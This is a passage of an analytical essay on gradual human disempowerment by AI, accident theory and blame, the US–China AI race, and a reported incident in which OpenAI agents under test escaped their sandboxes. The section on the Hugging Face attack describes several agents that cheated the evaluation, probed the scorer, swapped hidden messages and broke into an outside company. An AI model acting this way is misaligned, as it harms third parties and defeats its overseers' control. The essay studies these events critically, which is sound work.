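The natural remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to protect them from a failing economy just as the state had less reason to listen to them. Duvenaud also expects politics to become harsher. If people can get ahead only by winning a larger payment from the state, they may become full-time activists who compete for shares of a sum that none of them helps to increase. He thinks governments would respond by restricting protest.

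Oil states vary, though. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway. In Saudi Arabia, members of a privileged class hold comfortable make-work jobs that they can lose by causing trouble, while in Norway a strong democratic government committed to sharing the wealth. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, still taxes its citizens heavily, and passed a law in 1990 to save oil revenue in a public fund. The outcome there depended a good deal on what identifiable politicians did, not only on oil. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it is only a partial test of what would happen in a country that did not.

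Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group stage a coup, suggests a way round the burden-shifting problem in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper. The state would tax AI and use the money to give everyone a one-time sum. By law, people would have to invest it and could spend only the returns, so they would have an income without the government having to approve it each year. Kulveit objected in the comments that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson answered that this is already the case. Another commenter pointed out that losing savings is worse for people who cannot earn them back, such as pensioners, and that without paid work nobody could.

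The grant would still be safer than a yearly payment in one respect. A government can end a payment by failing to renew it, but it would normally have to pass a law to take away people's investments, and particular legislators would have to vote for that law.

### Who would have to act

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe it is currently possible to intervene and propose four kinds of intervention. They rarely say who should carry these out, usually writing "we", so the last column below is inferred from what each measure would require.

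| Kind of intervention | Examples from the paper | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | AI's share of national output; the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes; the complexity of new laws | Statistical offices, company regulators, researchers |
| Limit AI's influence | Human oversight of critical decisions; restrictions on AI owning assets; higher taxes on AI revenue; social norms against overly autonomous AI | Legislatures and finance ministries in many countries; the public, for norms |
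| Strengthen human influence | Faster and more representative democratic processes; AI delegates that argue for a person's interests; AI output that people can understand | Parliaments, AI developers, research funders |
| Align the whole system | Research on keeping human values in a society of people and AI systems | Universities and research funders |

Measurement is probably the easiest to start, because one country can do it alone. A statistical office could estimate AI's share of output, but a regulator would have to make companies disclose which decisions they had delegated to AI. It is harder to know what reading should cause alarm. The paper leaves open where any tipping point lies and how AI that helps people differs from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the concept still needs a formal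 definition even for armed forces alone, and suggests that long-term studies or forecasting methods might detect the loss of control early. Armed forces seem a good place to begin, since they have a chain of command and usually record who approved what.

Limits on AI's influence are the easiest measures to assign to a decision-maker, because only a legislature can forbid an AI system to own property or require a human signature on a court judgment. Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because they give up some of the economic value of AI. The more value a rule gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that success depends on international coordination, but do not say which countries should begin or which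 body should organise it.

Their proposal to tax AI revenue and redistribute it is also subject to their own warning about shifting the burden. They would use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors, but whether that helps depends on the job. The Saudi sinecures suggest that a job gives its holder no influence if the government could abolish it with no noticeable effect. An officer whose approval the law requires before police can use force would have some influence.

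Developers could build AI delegates, but Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was wholly on their side, since it might help them organise against the government. He expects officials to have systems that do whatever they ask, and the public to get weaker versions. "Gradual Disempowerment" is also cautious about direct democracy, because it could leave the state more exposed to whoever shapes opinion. Research on aligning a whole society can't yet be addressed to a particular minister or executive, because nobody knows what to ask them to do.

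None of the paper's listed examples is a delay in developing more capable AI. This gap is surprising because fairly few companies build the most advanced systems, and those companies are much easier to identify than the millions of firms and households that would later use them.

### Would the leaders lose power too?

Davidson accepts much of the mechanism but expects a different outcome. He argues that when wages disappear, profits still go to people who own capital, so wealth becomes concentrated among a few people rather than being lost to humans altogether. As long as those people have most of the money, they will also decide what kind of culture sells. Governments may stop caring about ordinary citizens, but a few dozen people would still run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson questions why they would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves. They could have honest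 AI advisers to warn them of what was coming, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as in the repeated game in the last section.

He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The number comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, so it isn't precise.

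Kulveit replied that states and large companies do not really have dozens of people controlling them. The person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. Kulveit assumes that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution's interests. If a government's AI serves the state in general, officials will end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state would fight that.

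Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit's account seems incomplete here. Today, institutions overrule their leaders through other people, such as judges who block an order or civil servants who delay it. AI staff would do the same only if somebody had built them to. So someone must choose whose instructions a government's AI follows and who may change them. That choice meets every part of the test for a decision point, and it comes early, while people still have the power to make it.

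David Krueger, also an author of the paper, said he could easily imagine leaders losing power. They might fail to cooperate because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. They might also accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Anyone who takes such a deal gains an advantage now, which pressures the others to do the same. Davidson objected that a leader could hand power to an AI that kept representing the leader's interests. Krueger answered that safe systems will probably perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition may stop people from using a safe system even when they know how to build it. This is a familiar multipolar trap. It also reintroduces misaligned AI, which is roughly what Davidson had said a convincing version of the story would need.

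Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned." Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks people could lose control even if AI meets that standard. Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment if AI meets it. Krueger considers today's systems already misaligned, so he doesn't find a scenario that depends on misalignment far-fetched.

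Davidson also tried to write the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so sellers stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. Hundreds of officials, owners and senior staff would have to coordinate to stop this. Many of them have come to believe that AI deserves the resources, or that what happens in twenty years does not matter, and they have little selfish reason to stop because their own lives remain comfortable. Davidson still thought this scenario unlikely, partly because he expects fewer people to be in charge.

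Spreading power among more companies and countries makes a dictatorship less likely, but it also makes it harder for leaders to agree to stop a drift that harms them all. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who worries about concentrated power, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. This might let courts and legislatures check the executive without adding more competitors to the AI race.

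Duvenaud thinks it most likely that people slowly lose their connection to the state while much of the military becomes automated, and that a coup or some other fast seizure of power follows. In that scenario, gradual change creates the conditions for the seizure, but a particular group of people carries it out, so his view is much closer to Davidson's than the two papers' titles suggest.

### Did kings drift out of power?

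Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the British monarchy to show how people can keep a title but lose the power that went with it. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the monarchy's loss of power took a great deal of violence. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed. Britain's American colonies rebelled over taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. On this account, British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after they had seen the alternative. The equivalent with AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, after which others surrendered.

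The critic is right about the main transfer of power. Charles I and Parliament quarrelled even over the customs revenue in Kulveit's example before the civil war. But although the change began with force, drift seems to have completed it. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown lands in return for a fixed annual payment, a bargain rather like the ones Krueger has in mind. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and the power to refuse has weakened from disuse.

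Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, fits his argument better. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they still missed most of the new wealth without anyone defeating them. It did take a political fight to reduce their power in Parliament. The House of Lords gave up most of its veto in 1911, after the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers.

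Another suggestion from the comments is that culture weakened the aristocracy from within. Most of the best writers were commoners, and Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because no defender of the nobility was as witty. AI could have the opposite effect by making it easy to produce witty defenders of any group, or of human control.

In all these cases, power passed from some people to others. The winners usually had something the old rulers needed, such as money, labour or soldiers. The history is therefore good evidence for the paper's explanation of where influence comes from, but weak evidence that everybody could lose influence at once.

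### Resistance, measurement and what would settle the dispute

If people have influence because they are needed, they might use it before they lose it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, such as strikes, revolts or new laws. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people whom it displaces. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, because their institutions absorb such shocks differently.

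Jedlička's historical cases are mixed. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's screenwriters, whom the studios still needed, did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the studios' use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but argue that security forces equipped with AI could prevent it. They are describing a later stage than the writers' strike, so resistance could work now and fail later.

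Davidson and Kulveit both expect wages to make up a shrinking share of national income, so a fall in that share would not show which of them is right. They differ over what happens to the people at the top. If Davidson is right, we should see the owners of AI collecting the money that workers lose, and leaders should be able to reverse decisions made by AI. If Kulveit is right, we should see growing amounts of money moving without instructions from anyone, and leaders who try to take back delegated decisions should fail.

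The paper proposes measuring how much AI systems spend unsupervised, which would help, but an owner who delegates everything may still be able to take back control. Recording how often ministers and executives overrule an AI recommendation, and whether their decision holds, would be more informative. Agreements between the leading companies would be evidence too. If a few dozen well-advised people repeatedly failed to keep an agreement that protected their own power, Davidson's main argument would look weak.

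The first large measurement, published in January 2026, was about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including Duvenaud, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some who had sent its drafts later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though a change in who was sending ratings might explain it.

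None of this shows that institutions have stopped needing people, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection that is still a hypothesis. Before AI replaces workers outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the teams' output reflects human values less faithfully, important work would drift away from what people want.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which has more bearing on Davidson's dispute with the paper. This fits the market for flattery that Davidson described when arguing against his own position. Here the decision clearly belongs to AI developers, who choose how much weight to give users' immediate approval when they train a model. A developer could give it less weight, but would risk losing some of those users to a rival that did not.

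## Accident accounts and what they say about blame

People argue about who is at fault for an accident even though nobody intended it. Engineers and sociologists have had this argument for decades over reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, and their theories differ widely in how much they attribute accidents to human choice.

### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, which made things much worse. Perrow thought it unfair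 to blame them, since nobody in the room could have worked out in time what was happening.

Perrow traced what he called "normal accidents" to two properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next so fast that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a plant small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however good the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

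This leaves operators few real choices, but the people above them can still make the major decision of whether to have the system at all. Perrow recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting some other technologies, and keeping chemical plants and airliners while making them safer. Other researchers objected that aircraft carrier crews run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. The dispute is hard to settle because a good safety record may only mean that the accident has not happened yet.

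Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, finds choices at many more levels. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators are supposed to keep companies within safe limits, managers to do the same for their staff, and staff for machines. Each needs accurate information about the level below. An accident happens when somebody in this chain fails to act, does the wrong thing, acts too late or stops too soon, often because they are wrong about what is happening further down.

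One of her cases is Walkerton, a small town in Ontario where contaminated drinking water killed seven people in 2000 and made more than 2,000 ill. The obvious culprits were the two brothers who ran the waterworks, where staff had been faking chlorine readings. One of the brothers also hid a bad test result from health officials. Leveson's analysis also covers the provincial government, which had left water testing to private laboratories four years earlier without requiring them to tell health officials about contamination. It includes the environment ministry, whose inspectors had found problems at the waterworks and not followed them up. Leveson thinks blame gets in the way of safety, so she was not looking for more people to punish. In her view, investigators stop once they have a culprit, and staff who fear punishment hide what they know.

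The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold, and seven astronauts died. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against it. NASA managers challenged their advice, and the company's managers then overruled their own engineers. The usual explanation is that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly broke the safety rules.

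Vaughan had also expected to find that they broke the rules, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had followed them. Engineers first saw damage to the seals in 1981. They analysed it, judged that there was still enough safety margin, and recorded it as an acceptable risk in the formal review before the next flight. As this happened repeatedly, slightly worse damage came to look ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning deviation from the designers' expectations, not from the rules.

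Her account includes many more decisions than the story about reckless managers. At every flight review after 1981, somebody could have grounded the shuttle until NASA had redesigned the seal. On the evening before the launch, somebody could have plotted seal damage against temperature for every earlier launch, which would have made the danger from cold much clearer. At some of these points, though, people did not know enough to see a need to step in, because the damage looked tolerable to those who examined it. After the disaster, NASA redesigned the seals, and many of the managers involved left or changed jobs. Those changes did not prevent the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts in 2003, after NASA had for years treated a different problem, damage from falling foam, as routine.

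### Does the word "accident" excuse anyone?

AI researchers had a similar argument in January 2023. In his forum post against dividing AI risks into accident and misuse, Krueger wrote that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built the technology. He expected developers to deploy AI recklessly even though the danger was obvious. He wrote that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, asked what to call a catastrophe that the people who switched on the AI had not wanted. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

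Suppose a developer knows that its agents sometimes break out of their tests, and runs the next test anyway. Krueger objects to the word "accident" because it implies that the developer did not want a break-out but leaves out that the developer accepted the chance of one.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper that defines structural risk, understood the words in the opposite way. He wrote that "accident" seems to invite blame when a company's product fails. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounded to him much more as though the problem lay in the structure and no specific person or organisation was at fault.

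The Boeing case supports him well. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and 346 people died. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and in 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the regulator. The crashes also have a structural explanation, that Boeing was hurrying to match a more fuel-efficient Airbus, but people who gave it still named Boeing's choices.

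Krueger called Shah's comment a good point. He still thought "structural" was often the better description of reality, but he could see a rhetorical argument against using it. He remained worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives to be less careful. This is almost the reverse of his first objection, which was that the word "accident" led people to expect too little of developers, rather than to leave everything to them.

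Others in the thread were just as divided. Olivier Coutu wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" had assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger warned against replacing the word with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would assume that the term was about someone else. Vaughan's managers would have made the same assumption. Nobody in the thread had data on how the public interprets these words, but the disagreement among specialists suggests that the word alone does not determine who gets blamed.

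Shah limited his claim to technology a company has deployed, and agreed that in other situations "accident" suggests nobody is to blame. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, so by that rule the company should have escaped most of the blame.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI did not escape blame. On 24 August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight". Two days later, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). California sued in November.

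OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure how well unreleased models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The sandboxes shared a service from which agents could install software. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes there, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both. In late June, agents took administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. Security staff found the takeover the next day, shut the service down and closed the security holes they knew about.

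OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material about their test. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI also gave outside investigators six days at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog. The agents had found a way to cheat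 on the test within hours. They kept going to find out how the scorer worked, because they assumed it would also check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

### An accident with many authors

OpenAI presented the event as an accident, calling it an outlier that involved a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. The agents also exploited flaws in the shared service that its maker did not know about.

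Perrow's theory fits the last few days well. A service meant for installing software connected sandboxes that OpenAI thought were separate, which is the kind of hidden interaction he described. Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The theory fits the previous six weeks much less well, because staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July and had days or weeks to respond to each.

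People at OpenAI had also chosen each part of the confluence. They had trained the model chiefly responsible to be persistent and to work with other agents, and they used a test whose creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's two accounts contain at least five decisions that could have gone another way:

| Decision | Alternative | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks that might be impossible | Remove them, or train agents to report them and stop | Probably large. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. |
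| Late May: not acting on the internal team's sighting | Tell the security leaders and close the service | Possibly large, because the model was still in training and went on learning from the access it had |
| Running the tests without monitors that read the agents' reasoning | Use the monitors that OpenAI already ran on much of its other work | Large by OpenAI's estimate, which is more than a day's warning before the break-in |
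| 27 June: letting the test continue after an alert | Stop it | Uncertain |
| 7 July: restarting the tests | Wait until somebody understood what the agents had been doing | Very large for this attack |

OpenAI's estimate for the monitors is probably too favourable. It applies to the company's monitoring system in late August, after staff had used their knowledge of the attack to make the system better at catching this kind of behaviour. The monitors in July might have missed more.

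The decision of 27 June matters less than the later decision to restart the tests. OpenAI did interrupt the tests about a week after 27 June, when it shut the service down, but the agents got out again within a day or so of the restart. A pause helps only if somebody uses it to find out what went wrong. Yet the restart is the decision for which OpenAI identifies nobody, and it appears in the summary only as "cybersecurity evaluations resumed".

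### Who knew what on 7 July

Leveson's method is especially useful here because an investigator using it looks at what the people who restarted the tests believed. On 27 June, the staff who answered the alert worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. So two groups, one in May and one in June, had seen the most important fact about the agents' behaviour, but it had not reached the people in charge. Those leaders treated the incident as a break-in through stolen administrator rights. They took away the agents' shared login and blocked the route they knew about, which was sensible if the break-in was the whole problem.

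A search for one culprit might end with the on-call employee who advised against stopping the test. Leveson's questions lead higher up the organization, to whoever had not required staff to report escapes and whoever had left it unclear who could stop a test. The new rules OpenAI announced in August suggest that it came to the same conclusion. They cover when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

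OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much it admitted. It conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the summary of the same day that they "should have".

Vaughan's theory only partly fits what happened at OpenAI. The same community of NASA engineers looked at damaged seals for years and grew used to them, whereas different teams at OpenAI saw different signs over a few weeks and had little time to get used to them. The theory applies better to cheating, because developers had come to expect some of it. OpenAI described cheating by agents as a long-standing problem in the field, said it finds and fixes most instances, and noted that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut. When it reviewed its records after the attack, it found that cheating and probing of the computer system had increased while it was training the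 models, and that training had sometimes rewarded both. Running hacking tests with the safeguards off was also normal practice, so much of the dangerous behaviour did not require anyone to break a rule.

### What California's lawsuit adds

California rejected the accident account. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

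Its central claim is that the attack was foreseeable, which is true or false depending on how one describes the attack. It was clearly foreseeable that agents might try to reach the internet through the shared service, because they had already done so in May and people at OpenAI had seen them do it. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which software flaws the agents would use, or that Hugging Face would be the victim. Bonta also called the attack one of "80 known incidents", which is hard to reconcile with a rare confluence of events, although much depends on how serious the other 79 were.

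OpenAI's reply was closer to a structural account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Shah had worried about a problem being treated as the whole industry's and so as nobody's in particular. Still, the reply has some merit. METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI had not run this test, another company's agents might well have broken out of a different test.

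But the defence also helps California. If every major developer had identified the problem, OpenAI presumably knew about it too, and had more reason to watch its agents. OpenAI could also have afforded to run monitors on a hacking test, despite the competition. After the attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost.

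In California's account, Bonta named OpenAI as responsible and blamed its culture. A company can pay a penalty or obey a court order, but blaming it or its culture doesn't identify who approved the restart or who decided that these tests did not need monitors. If the case goes to trial, lawyers may be able to find out from emails and testimony, so a lawsuit can uncover more than an investigation that depends on the company's permission.

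METR's investigation shows how much depends on that permission. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period starts on the day of the restart, so it excludes the sighting in May, the alert in June and the takeover of the shared service. The best independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did, and the evidence about what people decided comes mostly from OpenAI. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. One reader of *Brief independent investigation* wanted the investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and thought the law might have to require it.

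About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and well before its own report came out, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. It proposed asking mainly what drove the agents to misbehave and how training and deployment produced those motives. These are good questions, but Leveson would also ask who had the authority to stop the agents and what that person had heard.

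### The Medicare portal

A second incident shows the difference between an accident and how people respond to it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

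The breach itself may have been entirely accidental, but that wouldn't explain the delay in disclosing it, because people are responsible for telling a government about a breach. The delay meets the test for a decision point, since disclosing sooner was an obvious alternative with few drawbacks. Replaceability is also barely relevant, because no rival could have made the disclosure in OpenAI's place.

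It is unclear when OpenAI knew. If it found out only in September, the delay was a failure of detection, resulting from earlier decisions about what to monitor. If someone there knew in June or July, then someone chose to wait or had no clear duty to report it. OpenAI was able to act quickly once it linked its agents to the attack, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

An earlier warning would have let Australian officials check the portal's records and close the hole months sooner, though it could not have undone the breach. If news of the breach had reached OpenAI's security leaders in June, they would also have had one more reason to hesitate before restarting the tests on 7 July.

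## The case for naming the people who choose

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by pointing out that every major lab had the same problem. A decision-level account can list what one company's staff did under competitive pressure, but its strongest version also explains where the pressure came from. Particular people argued for a race between nations, paid for the advertisements and wrote it into policy, although the race looks like a fact of international life. The race narrative is a good test of this view because it is recent and much of its history is public.

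### Who made the case for a race

*When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China. Liu told the story for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took notice. By 2018 Mark Zuckerberg was using the threat of Chinese competition to argue against regulation. After a scandal over Facebook users' data, he told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

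Liu names many others who took up the argument, and what they said can be set beside what they wanted:

| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, 2021 | China's progress should concern all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI; tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment |
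| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the US | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake the US if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls on chips |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls on chips |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | California's safety bill SB 1047 would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
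| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster building of data centres; looser copyright rules |

Altman's claim is the most damaging example. According to the New Yorker, whose reporting Liu cites, one official later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". For most of the others, the evidence is their public statements and what they stood to gain. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, but that does not show that Wang's warnings were the reason. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models before release. But his main public objection was that it singled out the largest models, so it is hard to say how much the China argument mattered. Liu accepts that some of these people believed what they said. She also names Transformer's own main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy,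 because it paid for two research groups that appear to have shaped President Biden's China policy.

The disagreement over chips is better evidence for the decision-level view than anyone's motives, because the race with China alone could hardly have led to two opposite policies. Amodei and Nvidia both start from that race and reach opposite positions, as did the Biden and Trump administrations. In October 2022, Biden's officials cut China off from advanced chips. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

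The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued more broadly in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that nothing about AI is inevitable. In its view, a few companies dominate partly because they control data and computing power. It said they also benefit from talk of a race, which presents their products as national assets that governments should support and never restrain. Governments, too, have presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a 2022 comparison by Bareis and Katzenbach that found this in policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany.

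### How real is the rivalry?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing as hard as some American executives say. If it were, many of the executives' statements would be fair warnings. They find that China's government mainly wants AI to spread through the economy, and that it has neither made AGI a national target nor started anything like a Manhattan Project. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies. Liu adds that the state has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a national AGI project would need. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warned that the US could provoke it into doing so, and that the US might then lose the race, end up in a war, or win but lose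 control of what it had built.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the race metaphor. They see no finish line, because neither the United States nor China could make a lead permanent without conquering or crippling the other. Rivals can also learn from the leader. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but rivals could see that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If competitors can copy the leader this fast, an American company that speeds up will also speed up Chinese ones.

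This argument is weakest if AI systems could improve themselves quickly, because a lead of a few months might then be enough to put one country permanently ahead. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the limit. That is plausible but far from certain. They also concede that some technological leads, such as the one in machines that print advanced chips, have lasted for decades, and that an American lead in AI is worth having.

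The best case that the rivalry is real holds whether or not China is chasing AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Xi Jinping told the country in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that US companies would mostly obey an agreement to limit AI because it would be legally enforced, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. Since China is behind in advanced models and chips, it would gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

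That is a serious objection to any limit that delays American companies and that nobody can verify in China. How serious depends on the length of the delay and how far behind China is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But he attributes Chinese labs' shortage of computing power partly to American export controls, so the lower spending is weak evidence that they are less ambitious.

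The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Alvin Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that competition with China is real, but that the idea of a finish line with a permanent prize needs more scrutiny. This middle position seems to fit the evidence best. Nobody in Washington made the rivalry up, but people added the claim that neither side can risk leaving it, and opponents of regulation rely mostly on that claim.

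Belief in a race can also help cause one, as in a trust dilemma. Liu reports a conversation at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, just as the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this declaration made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A single remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates the mechanism well.

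### The order Trump did not sign

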